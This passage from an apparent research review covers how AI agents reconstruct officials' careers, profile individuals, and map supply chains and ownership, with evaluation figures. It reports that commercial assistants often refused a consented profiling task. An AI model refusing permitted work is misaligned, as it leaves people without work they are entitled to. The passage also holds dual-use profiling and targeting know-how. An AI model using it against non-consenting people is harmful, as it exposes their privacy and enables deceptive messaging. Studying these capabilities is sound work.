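The agent found many posts that Wikipedia's editors had left out, such as early jobs, work outside politics and positions held alongside a bigger one, but it also reported slightly more false ones. Most of the gain remained when the agent could not open Wikipedia, so it was doing more than copying an encyclopedia and adding to it. The agent evidently adds less where human editors have missed less. In China, where official biographies follow a standard form and Baidu Baike is thorough, it improved F1 by only 2.7 points.

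The third experiment tested whether the agent's note-taking matters now that models can read very long texts. Zhu and colleagues took the pages from one set of searches and gave models either the full text, about 300,000 tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word), or passages the agent had selected while searching, about 30,000 tokens. The selected passages raised recall twice as much as the full text, even though the full text contained all the same information. Models missed more facts as the text got longer and as the share of non-English text rose. An agent therefore has to condense the information it finds.

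### Who decides what the true posts are?

All these scores depend on a list of true facts, and Zhu and colleagues built theirs largely from the output of the systems under test. For each official, they pooled nine biographies: four written by agents, four coded by models from Wikipedia, and one produced by a person from Wikipedia. Any fact in at least five of the nine went on the list automatically. A rarer fact went on the list only if another model, GPT-5-mini, judged that the pages the agents had saved supported it.

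This inflates measured recall, because a post that no system found is not on the list. Suppose an official has held 40 posts, the nine biographies together contain 30 of them, and the agent found 27. Its measured recall is 27/30, or 0.90, but its true recall is 27/40, or 0.68. A smaller bias favors Wikipedia, because five of the nine biographies come from the same Wikipedia page, and an error on that page could get onto the list unchecked. The comparison between systems is sounder than the absolute scores, since the agent's extra posts had supporting evidence. Two research assistants checked the verdicts for 20 ministers and agreed with about 91 percent of them.

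Zhu and colleagues note that their F1 scores exceed the agreement between human coders on similar datasets, but the two measures are not directly comparable. Agreement of 0.80 means that two people made the same entry 80 percent of the time, while F1 measures how well one set of entries matches a list of true ones. Two coders can agree perfectly and both miss a post. The only direct comparison with people is the first experiment, which involved no searching.

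The difference in cost is clearer. In the second experiment, agents cost about 21 cents per official, so covering everybody in WhoGov would cost about $12,000. Zhu and colleagues estimate that human coding costs $6.25 per official, for 15 minutes spent reading a supplied page. Having the person search for the page as well would cost much more.

### Facts that are not on Wikipedia

*PolitNuggets* (Zhu, 2026) is a harder test by the first author of that study. Agents must reconstruct the careers of 400 officials, half of them American legislators and half cabinet members from other countries. The test covers more than 10,000 facts, but an agent gets credit only for those missing from the official's Wikipedia page.

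The system divides the work among a supervisor, a searcher and a coder. The supervisor keeps a summary of what is known and a list of what is missing, and gives the searcher one task at a time. The searcher finds and opens pages, reports back, and saves useful passages with their sources in an archive. After three failed attempts to fill the same gap, the supervisor moves on. When the supervisor decides that more searching is not worthwhile, or the run reaches 100 model calls, the coder fills in the form from the supervisor's summary and the archive. Without the archive, F1 fell by about 0.05 because the searcher's summaries left out details the coder needed.

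Zhu scored the results at two levels. The event level requires the correct role, organization and years. The stricter level also requires the exact title and the start and end months, each to within one month. Some runs began with the official's Wikipedia page and others with only a name.

| System | Starts with | Event F1, US | Event F1, other | Strict F1, US | Strict F1, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
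| Grok 4 Fast | Name only | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 Fast | Wikipedia page | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Name only | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Wikipedia page | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen-3 225B | Wikipedia page | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Grok's scores hardly changed when it started without the Wikipedia page, but it searched more, averaging 14.5 steps instead of 11.2. The scores are lower than the 0.87 to 0.89 in the earlier study largely because they exclude facts already in Wikipedia, which are usually the easy ones.

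Most systems did worse on foreign officials than on US officials. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did about as well on both when given a Wikipedia page to start from. Records on foreign officials are more often in other languages, and models that had more trouble reading foreign-language passages also had a larger drop in performance on foreign officials.

Zhu ran these tests between September and November 2025 on models chosen partly because they were cheap, none of which was the best available at the time. Agents have since improved quickly on the general lists used by Gupta and colleagues. An official's career is also a kind of list, so today's best agents would probably score well above 0.77 here too, though an obscure post is harder to find than most items on those lists.

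The comparison omits GPT-5-mini, which often repeated its searches without finishing. Yu and colleagues found that the same model often stopped too early. Whether a model stops at the right point seems to depend heavily on the task and on the software around it.

### Missed posts and wrong details

Starting from only a name, Grok 4 Fast had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.69 on events for American officials. Nine in ten of the posts it reported were real, but it missed about three in ten of the posts on the list. Removing every false post would raise F1 only to about 0.82:

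$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.69}{1 + 0.69} \approx 0.82$$

Finding every missing post at the same precision would raise it to about 0.95:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.90 \times 1}{0.90 + 1} \approx 0.95$$

Agents are weakest at finding every post a person holds, because they find each post through something they have already read. A minister's official biography leads to the ministry, the party and perhaps an earlier employer. But a seat on an association's board may appear only on that association's website, which an agent reading the biography would have no reason to search.

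One of Zhu's worked examples is Erik Solheim, a former Norwegian environment minister who later led the UN Environment Programme. The agent started with government and parliamentary pages, noticed a mid-1980s gap in his career, and filled it with a consulting job from a Norwegian encyclopedia. Of the 18 career entries on the list of true facts, the agent got eight fully right and three partly right, and missed seven.

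Five of those seven misses were among the nine positions that Solheim took up after leaving the UN and still held, mostly advisory and board roles in the energy industry and environmental groups. The agent missed only two of the nine earlier entries. This is one case, but it suggests caution when using an agent to find out what a person does now. The agent also found evidence for at least two current positions that were not on the list, and Zhu's scoring method allows credit for such finds.

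Errors in titles and dates lower precision as well as recall. On the strict measure, Grok's precision for American officials fell from 0.90 to 0.60 and its recall from 0.69 to 0.46. Both fell by about a third, so roughly one in three of the posts it had correctly identified had a wrong or missing month or an inexact title. The year is often enough for a study of how ministers' careers develop, but not for someone who needs to know whether an official had already left when a contract was signed.

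Zhu also had the models write the same biographies from memory. They scored between 0.15 and 0.25 on events, while Grok, given only a name and a web connection, scored 0.77 and 0.71. The test exaggerates this difference because it excludes facts on Wikipedia, which models are most likely to remember. Even so, the agent must have learned most of the scored facts during the search. This is discouraging for developers who hope to make a system safer by leaving institutional knowledge out of its training, because an average of about 15 steps with ordinary tools made up for most of what the model did not know.

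The models that remembered more also tended to do better as agents, perhaps because background knowledge helps a model choose search words and tell namesakes apart. A model without such knowledge might therefore be a somewhat worse researcher, but with only four models in the comparison, this is little more than a guess.

### Company officers

There is much less evidence for companies. In *Scaling Archival Research with Agentic AI*, a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, Molnár (2026) tried to extract the executives and directors of 150 American companies from the documents they filed before selling shares to the public. Molnár calls the system agentic, but its model was too weak to follow a four-step plan, so the program fixed the order of the steps. The system is an extraction pipeline that reads one section of one document and does not search the web.

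Across the 137 companies that Molnár could score, 78 percent of the people named by the best version of the pipeline were correct, and it found 55 percent of the people on a hand-collected list. The model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, is small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card and was old by 2026. Much of the shortfall in recall comes from the pipeline rather than the model. The pipeline reads only the management section of each filing, but the hand-collected list includes people named in other sections, which an agent could open.

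Having the same model check its own work in a second pass used nearly three times as much text and brought no measurable gain. The second pass recovered some missing executives but also added names that did not belong. Splitting the job into two steps, first listing the people and then classifying their roles, helped more. The one-step version failed completely on 27 filings, usually because the instructions and the text together were too long for the model.

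Errors about individuals accumulate across a management team, so even the best version got everyone right in only seven of the 110 filings that every version processed. That is acceptable for a researcher comparing thousands of companies, but not for someone who needs to know everyone on one particular board. Stronger models would surely do better, so the thesis's results are best read as a lower bound.

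### What models can do and what products allow

Most people with jobs, unlike ministers and directors of listed companies, do not expect strangers to look up their careers. Lin, Pi and colleagues therefore tested their system only on ten people who had agreed to it, as they describe in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*. The system was built at the University of California, San Diego, and ran on Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In February 2026, it received only each person's name and compiled a profile of their jobs, education, publications and professional contacts from public sources. A human analyst did the same job with no time limit.

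| | Accuracy (precision) | Coverage (recall) | Fields with contradictions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81% | 73% | 18% | 1.5 hours |
| System without the merging step | 67% | 70% | 42% | 2 hours |
| Human analyst | 95% | 93% | 0% | 4.2 hours |

These figures correspond to an F1 of about 0.77 for the system and 0.94 for the analyst. The comparison probably favors the analyst, because the answer list seems to have started as the analyst's findings, which each subject then corrected. But the gap is large, and the contradictions alone would make the system's profiles hard to use without checking. In one profile, the system could not determine which of several American and European universities the person had attended. Another finding, a link to a start-up, was based only on one repost on a professional network.

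The merging step identifies which facts refer to the same entity and chooses between conflicting values. Adding it cut contradictions by more than half and left coverage almost unchanged. Collecting facts was apparently easier for these models than working out which ones belonged together.

Lin and colleagues also gave the task to two commercial assistants, Claude and ChatGPT Deep Research, with the same explanation that the subject had consented. The assistants often refused. Lin and colleagues do not give a refusal rate, and both products have changed since February 2026, so the finding shows only that refusals were common enough to interfere with the task.

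A refusal reflects a rule about how a product should behave and isn't evidence that the model would do the job badly. Developers can train the rule into the model or write it into the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), a study of how agents profile people, includes an example of such instructions. Under these instructions, the assistant must decline any request to identify or profile a private individual, briefly explain why and offer a harmless alternative. The protected details include health, beliefs, political affiliation, daily routines and exact home or work location.

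Those instructions protect party membership, which is a standard entry in a minister's biography. Looking it up is therefore routine research on a minister but an invasion of privacy for some other people. An assistant has to tell these cases apart from a name and a short request, so it will sometimes refuse legitimate work, as it did with the consenting volunteers.

Rules like these protect people from casual users of a product, but do much less against someone who builds a system on another model without them. The practical fear is that they will use the profiles to write convincing messages. Other researchers have tested such messages on volunteers. Refusals also make capability hard to measure from outside. A test that counted every refusal as a failure would show the most capable assistants as unable to compile a profile at all, even though weaker models can.

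### From ministers to ordinary staff

Public officials are an easy case because governments announce appointments, parliaments publish members' careers, and newspapers report resignations. In Zhu and colleagues' Chinese sample, 78 percent of the pages that the agent used came from news media or the government. An agent can also check these sources against each other, and they are usually dated. By contrast, few employers announce that a purchasing manager has left.

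The political studies also supplied the names, and the task was to find which posts each person had held. For the timber merchant, an agent would have to start from a post and find the person who holds it. Human coders had already done this for ministers by compiling WhoGov, but no such roster exists for the staff of private firms. The agent would have to find out who works at Tolvane before it could research anyone, and it could easily pick up an employee of the shopfitter with the same name.

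The volunteers in San Diego were closer to ordinary employees, but they too were easier to research than average. Lin and colleagues say most of them had a rich academic or professional presence online, and caution that the results may not hold for people with little information online or with profiles in other languages. With the same models, coverage for a typical employee would therefore probably be lower than 73 percent.

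The merchant, however, needs only one current name, not anyone's whole career, and a single search finds it if Tolvane lists its purchasing manager on its website. How much an agent can learn about ordinary staff therefore depends largely on whether their employer wants outsiders to reach them, so sales staff and press officers are easy to find. The people who approve payments or run the machines may have left no public trace of their role, in which case a better model would not help.

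## Can agents map which firms supply and own one another?

Once the timber merchant knows who buys wood for Tolvane, they need to find out who supplies it now. This is often harder to find than a job title, because the two firms may have no reason to publish their relationship.

Even large companies know little about their supply chains beyond the firms they pay directly. Supply chain researchers call those firms tier 1, their suppliers tier 2, and so on. Most firms can see only tier 1, according to *Unlocking Supply Chain Economic Value Through Multi-Tier Supplier Network Visibility* (Cermeño and Rodas, 2026). *Automating Supply Chain Disruption Monitoring via an Agentic AI Approach* (AlMahri, Xu and Brintrup, 2026) estimates that a typical carmaker has hundreds of suppliers in tier 1, thousands in tier 2 and tens of thousands further up. Companies have good reason to map these further tiers,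 because more than a third of supply disruptions start beyond tier 1, according to research reviewed in the same paper.

### Why supply links are hidden, and how they leak

Disclosure rules reveal only a small part of the network. In China, listed firms typically report just their five largest suppliers and five largest customers, and the rules don't cover unlisted firms. Tax offices know much more, because value-added tax records can show who paid whom. *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (Köse, Diem and colleagues, 2026) mentions such records from Ecuador, Belgium and Hungary, but researchers have trouble getting them, and each set covers only one country. In the tax-record studies the paper cites, firms have 30 to 50 trading links on average, and about 55 percent of links change from one year to the next, so a map of them would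 quickly go out of date.

Many relationships that a firm keeps quiet about still become public because others mention them. *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs* (Fukada and Mizuno, 2026) describes the main ways this happens. Suppliers advertise well-known customers to look credible, local governments announce industrial partnerships and procurement projects, and trade media report on new production and investment. The Merrow Hotels press release that pointed to Tolvane's likely biggest customer is one example.

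Fukada and Mizuno expect these leaks to leave out confidential, routine and strategically sensitive relationships, so two firms may have dealings even if a map shows no link between them.

Earlier attempts to collect such links with language models used narrower sources. In *Enhancing Supply Chain Visibility with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, AlMahri, Xu and Brintrup (2024) turned public text into relationship maps, but Fukada and Mizuno point out that the text came only from Wikipedia. *Supply chain mapping through retrieval-augmented generation* (2026) describes a system that read American companies' annual filings and records of their investor calls. Starting from the electronics manufacturers Foxconn, Flex and Jabil, it produced a map with 4,644 nodes and 8,341 links. Köse and colleagues put its precision at about 0.83 and its recall below 0.20. Both kinds of source cover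 prominent companies best. Three studies from 2026 used other parts of the web.

### Search results for 130,685 Chinese firms

Fukada and Mizuno covered 4,509 firms listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen and 126,176 large unlisted ones. For each firm, a program sent Google five fixed queries about suppliers, customers and partners, and kept the titles and snippets of the top ten results per query without opening the pages. From these, Qwen3-Next-80B, an Alibaba model, extracted each partner, the type of relationship, the product, and the snippets that supported the link. The program then merged different names for the same firm and sorted the source websites into five tiers of credibility. People chose the firms, the queries and the stopping point, so the system is an extraction pipeline.

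The resulting web map has 61,086 links for the listed firms, 9.3 times as many as the 6,534 in CSMAR, a database that compiles what Chinese listed firms disclose. The map grows to 722,115 links with unlisted firms, which CSMAR isn't meant to cover.

Some of the web map's extra links are important. State Grid, the electricity network operator, has the most links in CSMAR, with 29, while the telecoms company Huawei has the most in the full web map, with 1,610. Huawei is not a listed firm, so CSMAR has no disclosures from it. Huawei still ranks first, with 260 links, when the map includes only links from companies' own websites.

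But the figure of 9.3 measures only the size of the map. Fukada and Mizuno did not check whether a sample of its links was correct, so nobody knows the map's precision. They also don't report how many of CSMAR's links appear in their map, which would have given some idea of its recall.

Part of the difference in size comes from counting rules. The model could label a relationship as a partnership or as membership of the same corporate group, while CSMAR records only suppliers and customers. The pipeline also sometimes treats two names for one firm as two firms, which creates duplicate links.

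Source quality matters even more. If the map includes only links from companies' own sites, official disclosures and trusted financial news, it has 27,790 links for listed firms, or 4.3 times as many as CSMAR. Without the financial news, it has 9,481, or about 1.5 times as many. More than half of the 61,086 links come from the lowest tier, which contains aggregators, forums and every site missing from the program's lists. Many of these links may still be correct, since the unlisted sites can include reliable trade websites.

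The pipeline used snippets because they take few tokens to read. In a side test on 100 listed firms, Fukada and Mizuno also had the program fetch the pages behind the snippets, and it retrieved 8,419 of 12,704. The full pages yielded 69,024 distinct links, 19.8 times the 3,488 found from snippets, but the model had to read 251 times as many tokens. Finding each link took about 560 tokens from snippets and 7,100 from full pages. At the same rate, reading full pages for all 130,685 firms would take about 640 billion tokens.

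It is unclear how many of the additional links are real. Full text gave almost 700 links per firm, compared with 30 to 50 for the average firm in tax records. Listed firms are much bigger than average, and some probably have hundreds of trading partners. But a long market report can mention dozens of companies, and the model may have attributed other firms' relationships to the firm it was researching. Checking a few hundred links by hand would have settled this.

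### What chip firms publish about themselves

Köse and colleagues used only the websites of semiconductor companies. They began with 21,245 firms from Orbis, a commercial company database, of which 8,538 had their own website. They took 170 million of these firms' pages from 2015 to 2025 from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A program then discarded pages that did not link to another chip firm's website, repetitive pages, and firms that the archive covered only sporadically, which left about 200,000 pages.

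GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, read each remaining page and returned one digit indicating which of the two firms supplied the other, which owned the other, or that they were partners. It was instructed to return zero if the text was unclear. Reading all the pages cost about $130. This system is also an extraction pipeline, and the model played a very small part in it.

The map links over 1,300 firms across the decade. In 2024 it had nearly 820 firms and 3,340 links, or about four links per firm. Tax records show many more links per firm, partly because they include every electricity bill and cleaning contract, while this map covers only dealings between chip firms. Köse and colleagues still conclude that their map captures only a small part of the real network, because firms never announce most of their links.

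Unlike Fukada and Mizuno, they had people check the model's work. Several annotators read 100 pages and recorded whether each one described a business relationship. The model had a precision of 0.884 and a recall of 0.704. Its accuracy was 0.79, and together these scores imply the following counts:

| | Annotators found a relationship | Annotators found none |
|---|---|---|
| Model reported a relationship | 38 pages | 5 pages |
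| Model reported none | 16 pages | 41 pages |

The precision is good for such a cheap model. The recall is easier to misread because it covers only pages that reached the model. The program had already discarded pages where a firm described a supplier without linking to the supplier's website, and the test doesn't count suppliers missed this way.

The sample may also make recall look too high. Köse and colleagues balanced it so that pages without a reported relationship would not dominate. If they did this using the model's own answers, as seems likely, the sample contains too few pages where the model reported no relationship, which are the pages where it can miss one. It missed a relationship on 16 of the 57 such pages in the sample. If these pages made up 80 percent of the whole collection, for example, recall would be about 0.44. Recall could be higher when counted by link rather than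 by page, because the model had several chances to find a link that a firm mentions on several pages.

The pipeline relied on its designers to notice a major gap in its data. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's AI chips, was missing from the archive for technical reasons. Köse and colleagues noticed because a map of the chip industry without TSMC is obviously wrong, and they collected its press releases and news pages separately. In an industry they knew less well, they could easily have missed the absence of a company this central.

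The map seems broadly right. When Köse and colleagues added up the links by country, the totals had a correlation of 0.64 with OECD statistics on trade between industries. They also saw NVIDIA become more central from 2022 and new links between American and Chinese firms become rarer. These checks support conclusions about the industry as a whole, but many individual links could still be wrong.

### A crawler that looks for gaps in its own map

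*Coverage-Aware Web Crawling for Domain-Specific Supplier Discovery via a Web-Knowledge-Web Pipeline* (Qi, Qi and Wagh, 2026) used the unfinished map to decide which pages to read next, whereas the two pipelines above collected everything in one pass. The search was for makers of semiconductor manufacturing equipment, and it started from 48 web addresses of directories, registries and known companies. GPT-4o-mini extracted companies, products, sectors, locations and the relationships between them from each page. After each round, a program identified unusually sparse parts of the map and searched industry directories for pages that might fill them. For instance, it found few makers of vacuum systems on the map, and later rounds added Edwards Vacuum and Leybold.

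The Tolvane agent did something similar when it found the customer field empty. In Qi and colleagues' system, though, human-written rules identify the gaps and rank the pages, and the language model only reads them, so the system is a more flexible pipeline but still some way short of an agent.

After five rounds and 144 pages, the system found 115 distinct company names. Of these, 19 were on a list of 195 equipment makers that Qi and colleagues had compiled from industry sources. Precision was therefore 0.165 (19/115) and recall was 0.097 (19/195). A simple crawler that followed links in order read 213 pages and found 160 names, 20 of them on the list. Looking for gaps reduced the number of pages read by about a third but did not find more of the listed companies.

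The map contains 542 relationships, but only two are explicit supply links between named companies. Another 33 are partnerships, and the rest cover companies' products, locations and sectors. Qi and colleagues had a language model compare a sample of 82 relationships with the source pages. Excluding five ambiguous cases, 66 percent were correct. Both supply links were correct, but only 53 percent of partnerships were, partly because partnerships were inferred from companies merely appearing on the same page.

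Qi and colleagues also report that every relationship in the map connects the right types of thing, such as a company and a location. Their program guarantees this by deleting any relationship that doesn't.

### Why the scores differ so much

Köse's and Qi's teams both used GPT-4o-mini to read their sources, but Köse's team reported a headline precision of 0.884 and Qi's reported 0.165. Most of this gap comes from how the two studies decided whether a result was correct. Köse's annotators checked whether a page really described the relationship that the model reported. Qi's team checked whether a company's name was on their list, so a genuine equipment maker missing from the list counted as an error. Because they compared names as text, a company listed under a slightly different name could also count as an error.

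Köse's map would score much lower if it were scored in Qi's way, against an answer list. The commercial database S&P Capital IQ can serve as that list. For the firms that appear in both sources, Köse and colleagues found 1,692 supply links, and S&P lists 380 of them. On this measure their precision would be 380/1,692, or 0.22, although people who read the pages put it at 0.884. Scoring Qi's map in Köse's way, by comparing relationships with the source pages, gives about 0.66. A real difference remains, but it is far smaller than the difference between the headline figures.

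| Study | What the model read | Who chose the pages | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukada and Mizuno | Search snippets | Fixed queries | Number of links, compared with a disclosure database |
| Köse and colleagues | Chip firms' own archived pages | Fixed filters | 100 pages, by hand |
| Qi and colleagues | Directories, company sites and pages they link to | Rules that look for gaps | Company names against a list; 82 relationships with a language model |

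The pages each study read explain most of the difference in how many supply links it found. Two links from 144 pages is one per 72 pages. Köse and colleagues found 3,407 distinct supply links in about 200,000 pages, or one per 59, even though they had selected pages that mentioned another chip firm. Their pages include repeated snapshots of the same site, and two links are too few for a reliable comparison, but explicit supply links seem to be rare on company websites and directories, whichever system reads them.

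Fukada and Mizuno's full pages yielded about eight links each, hundreds of times as many as Köse's. Their queries asked directly about suppliers and customers, and they counted partnerships too, so a higher yield makes sense. Their instructions also asked for all the relationships in the text, while Köse's model could report only one relationship per pair of firms on each page and had to return zero when in doubt. Some of the extra links are probably false, but it is impossible to tell how many without a precision check.

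People can therefore overrate or underrate these results. A large map isn't necessarily accurate, because a system that invented links would also produce one. Qi's low precision partly reflects an incomplete list, so it doesn't necessarily mean the system read carelessly. Fukada and Mizuno recommend using their map as a first screen to show researchers where to look more closely, which is sensible.

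### How many links do both sources miss?

The overlap between Köse's map and S&P Capital IQ also allows a rough estimate of how many links are missing from both, using a method from ecology called capture–recapture. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and release them, then make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the marked fish are probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake.

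Köse and colleagues matched 493 companies across the two sources. Among these companies, their map has 1,692 supply links, S&P has 3,031, and 380 links are in both. They do not estimate a total from these numbers, so the calculation here is an addition to their work. S&P has 380 of the 1,692 links that the websites revealed, or 22.5 percent. If S&P also has 22.5 percent of all the supply links between these companies, then the total $N$ follows from

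$$\frac{3{,}031}{N} = \frac{380}{1{,}692}$$

$$N = \frac{1{,}692 \times 3{,}031}{380} \approx 13{,}500$$

The two sources together contain 4,343 different links (1,692 + 3,031, minus the 380 that appear in both). Combining them would give about a third of the total, and the websites alone would give about an eighth.

This estimate depends on the two lists being independent, meaning that a link in S&P is no more likely than any other to appear on a company website. That is probably false. A large contract between two famous companies is more likely to appear in both places than a small contract between obscure ones. The overlap is then higher than it would be for independent lists, and the estimate of the total comes out too low. Suppose that a link in S&P is $k$ times as likely to be on the websites as a link that S&P lacks. The websites have 380 of S&P's 3,031 links, or 12.5 percent, so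 they would have $12.5/k$ percent of the others. They contain 1,312 links that are not in S&P, which gives

$$N = 3{,}031 + \frac{1{,}312\,k}{0.125} \approx 3{,}000 + 10{,}500\,k$$

With $k = 1$ this is the original 13,500. With $k = 2$ it is about 24,000.

Köse and colleagues' data confirm that the lists favor the same companies. They divided the firms into a well-connected core and a periphery. S&P has 40 percent of the website links between two core firms but only 11 percent of those between two peripheral firms. Applying the same formula separately to each type of link gives about 3,700 links within the core, 3,900 within the periphery and 7,200 between the two. The total is 14,900, about a tenth more than the single estimate. This corrects only for how well connected the firms are, so both lists may still favor big contracts within each group.

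False links, by contrast, make the estimate too high. A link that GPT-4o-mini invented will rarely appear in S&P, so it adds to the 1,692 but not to the 380. If 11.6 percent of the website links are false, in line with the precision on the hand-checked pages, and none of those is in S&P, the total falls from 13,500 to about 11,900. Failed name matches also raise the estimate, because a link that is in both lists is then counted as two different links.

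S&P's records run from 1996 to 2026, but the archived pages cover only 2015 to 2025, so some S&P links ended before the websites could show them. This also inflates the estimate. The estimated total covers many years, and if links change as fast as they do in tax records, far fewer would be active at any one time. The total also leaves out links so secret that neither source could have included them.

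The true number could therefore be well above or below 13,500. But the estimate would have to be far too high for the true number to be close to the 4,343 links in the sources, so most supply links between these companies are probably missing from both.

Qi and colleagues' own coverage estimate shows how fragile such calculations can be. They used a related formula, Chao1, which estimates the unseen part of a population from how many items turned up exactly once and exactly twice. Their crawler had found 664 companies, products, sectors and places, of which 587 had turned up once and 51 twice:

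$$664 + \frac{587^2}{2 \times 51} \approx 4{,}042$$

By that estimate, the crawler had found 16 percent of the total. But the reported 95 percent confidence interval for the total, 469 to 1,035, excludes the estimate itself and starts below the number of items already found. A curve fitted to the crawler's progress gives a third figure, 1,136. An agent that used such a figure to decide when to stop could stop much too early or much too late.

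### Ownership links

Ownership can change the meaning of a supply map. Two suppliers that look like alternatives may belong to the same corporate group and fail together. A supplier may also own part of its customer. Köse and colleagues give the example of NVIDIA, which planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, a major buyer of its chips.

Their map includes ownership links, but the model used the same digit for "owns" and "acquired" and recorded no percentages or dates. Control often depends on those details. If company A holds 60 percent of B, and B holds 60 percent of C, A can usually outvote the other shareholders in both companies, even though its economic share of C is only 36 percent. If A holds only 40 percent of B, it may have no control over C.

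The map also omits many ownership links by design. Köse and colleagues treated all companies that share a website as one firm, so Sony's chip subsidiary and its American phone subsidiary were both recorded as Sony. This prevents double counting, but it removes the links between a parent and the subsidiaries on its website, which are the most common kind of ownership link. The map also cannot show which of Samsung's national subsidiaries signed a contract.

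There is little evidence on how well language models trace who owns whom. The accuracy scores that Köse and colleagues report for relationship types combine ownership with supply and partnership. The closest label to ownership in Fukada and Mizuno's pipeline was for firms in the same group, and Qi and colleagues' relationship types did not include ownership.

Agents might map ownership better than supply, because many countries require companies to register their shareholders but almost none require them to register suppliers. An agent could follow a chain of owners from one register to the next until it reached a person, a listed company or a jurisdiction that keeps shareholders secret. This would be fairly easy to test in countries with open registers, where the correct chain is on record.

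### Agents that trace suppliers past the first tier

So far, people or fixed rules have chosen the pages. An agent is better suited to tracing a chain of suppliers, because each supplier's name is the starting point for the next search.

Some systems that their developers call agentic don't map supply or ownership links. AlMahri and colleagues' 2026 system has seven agents that read news about disruptions and use an existing supplier map to work out which of a carmaker's suppliers are affected. It scored an F1 between 0.96 and 0.99 on its core tasks across 30 invented scenarios, at about 8 cents per scenario. These scores show that language models can use a supplier map well, but not that they can build one.

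*Helicase* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that build the map with no human input beyond the question. A planner breaks the question into tasks. Search agents find and read web pages, reasoning agents combine the findings, and a coding agent adds firms and links to the map. The planner then identifies the least certain parts of the map and sends the agents out again. The process ends when further rounds no longer make the map more certain, or when it reaches a limit, which is 20 rounds for the hardest questions.

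One question was which Tesla components use lithium from Australian mines. In five rounds, Helicase built a map with 28 nodes and 45 links, from the ore through five mining companies, five refiners and three battery makers to Tesla's factories and products. It marked three nodes as uncertain. It also found a report that the Chinese refiner Ganfeng supplies Tesla directly, a link that a search limited to battery makers would have missed.

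Long and colleagues wrote 80 such questions about consumer goods, food, electronics and cars. Annotators compiled the answers from public sources, and experts reviewed them. The 20 hardest questions require the system to connect several obscure facts, and the correct answer to each is a small map of firms and the links between them. A reported link counts as correct only if both firms and the type of relationship match. A language model, ChatGPT 5.5, did the matching, and its decisions agreed with an expert's in more than 90 percent of the cases checked.

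| System | Web access | F1 for links, 20 hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Helicase, with Qwen3-Next-80B models | Yes | 0.83 |
| Helicase reduced to a single agent | Yes | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 0.57 |
| Agent that explores three lines of reasoning, with Qwen3-235B | Yes | 0.35 |
| Simple search agent, with Qwen3-235B | Yes | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | No | 0.22 |

An F1 of 0.83 for links several steps up a supply chain is a strong result, especially for a free model of modest size. Each question cost between 20 and 45 cents. Helicase's lead over its single-agent version suggests that dividing the work helped a lot. The comparison with the simple search agent is less fair, because that agent had to stop after eight steps, while Helicase could run up to ten searches in parallel for a single task.

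The table doesn't include a frontier model with web access, which would be the most interesting comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.57 from memory alone, better than both of the ordinary search agents. It would probably have done much better with the same tools, and stronger models have come out since. Its score also shows that a leading model already stores a good deal of information about the supply chains of famous companies. But an agent can do well without much stored information. Qwen3-235B scored only 0.22 from memory, and a smaller model from the same family reached 0.83 with search tools and a good system around it.

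Recall from memory was least reliable for suppliers. Long and colleagues asked which companies supply two ingredients in Procter & Gamble's hair products. Claude Opus 4.6 named some of the right products but gave wrong or unsupported supplier names. Helicase linked eight products to five suppliers and two distributors.

These results are subject to a selection effect because the questions concern companies such as Tesla, Procter & Gamble and McDonald's, which journalists and analysts write about constantly. The annotators could also find the answers in public sources, so missing an unpublished link could not lower the score. By the estimate above, most links between chip firms are missing from both company websites and a leading commercial database. An agent can search beyond those two sources, but an F1 of 0.83 on these questions doesn't mean it would find 83 percent of a company's real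 suppliers.

Helicase was also better at finding answers than at supporting them with sources. It correctly answered all 20 questions each asking for a single obscure fact, such as who mainly supplies the potatoes for McDonald's fries in the United States, but it cited sources suitable for checking the answer in only 65 percent of cases. A user would have had to redo part of the research to confirm the rest.

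Helicase's confidence scores are also not reliable enough to take at face value. The system gives each fact an uncertainty between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the uncertainty of each new search that supports the fact. Three searches with an uncertainty of 0.4 each reduce it to $0.4^3 = 0.064$, so the system treats the fact as nearly certain. This is reasonable if the searches find independent evidence, but if all three find copies of one mistaken news story, the system becomes just as confident in an error, as Long and colleagues acknowledge. On the hardest questions, average confidence and actual accuracy differed by 25 percentage points.

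Even a map in which every link is correct may not show whether Tesla's products contain Australian lithium. Ganfeng buys from an Australian mine and sells to Tesla, but a refiner can have several sources and many customers, so the lithium in a particular car could have come from somewhere else. Each added tier weakens the inference further, in addition to the errors that compound along the chain. Helicase's map shows routes by which Australian lithium can reach Tesla's products. To establish that it did, an investigator would need shipping or batch records, which companies seldom publish.

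## Can agents find and describe facilities and infrastructure?

A supply map names firms, but not the buildings where the timber merchant delivers. Public records show that Tolvane has two workshops, and a job advert shows that one of them makes sofas. Probably no open source describes how either workshop operates, such as which door takes deliveries or which machines stop when the dust extraction fails.

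Research on data centers shows how much harder each of these questions is than the last. Data centers are large buildings full of computers that run websites, cloud services and AI models. Many researchers track them because grid planners need to know where the next big electricity loads will be.

### Finding the buildings

For *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centers worldwide. They drew on 14,939 web pages from operators, governments, utilities and others, or about 1.5 pages per data center. They used commercial directories to help find candidates and merged records that described the same site. One such directory, Baxtel, advertises more than 8,000 sites, so much of the search may have consisted of combining existing lists.

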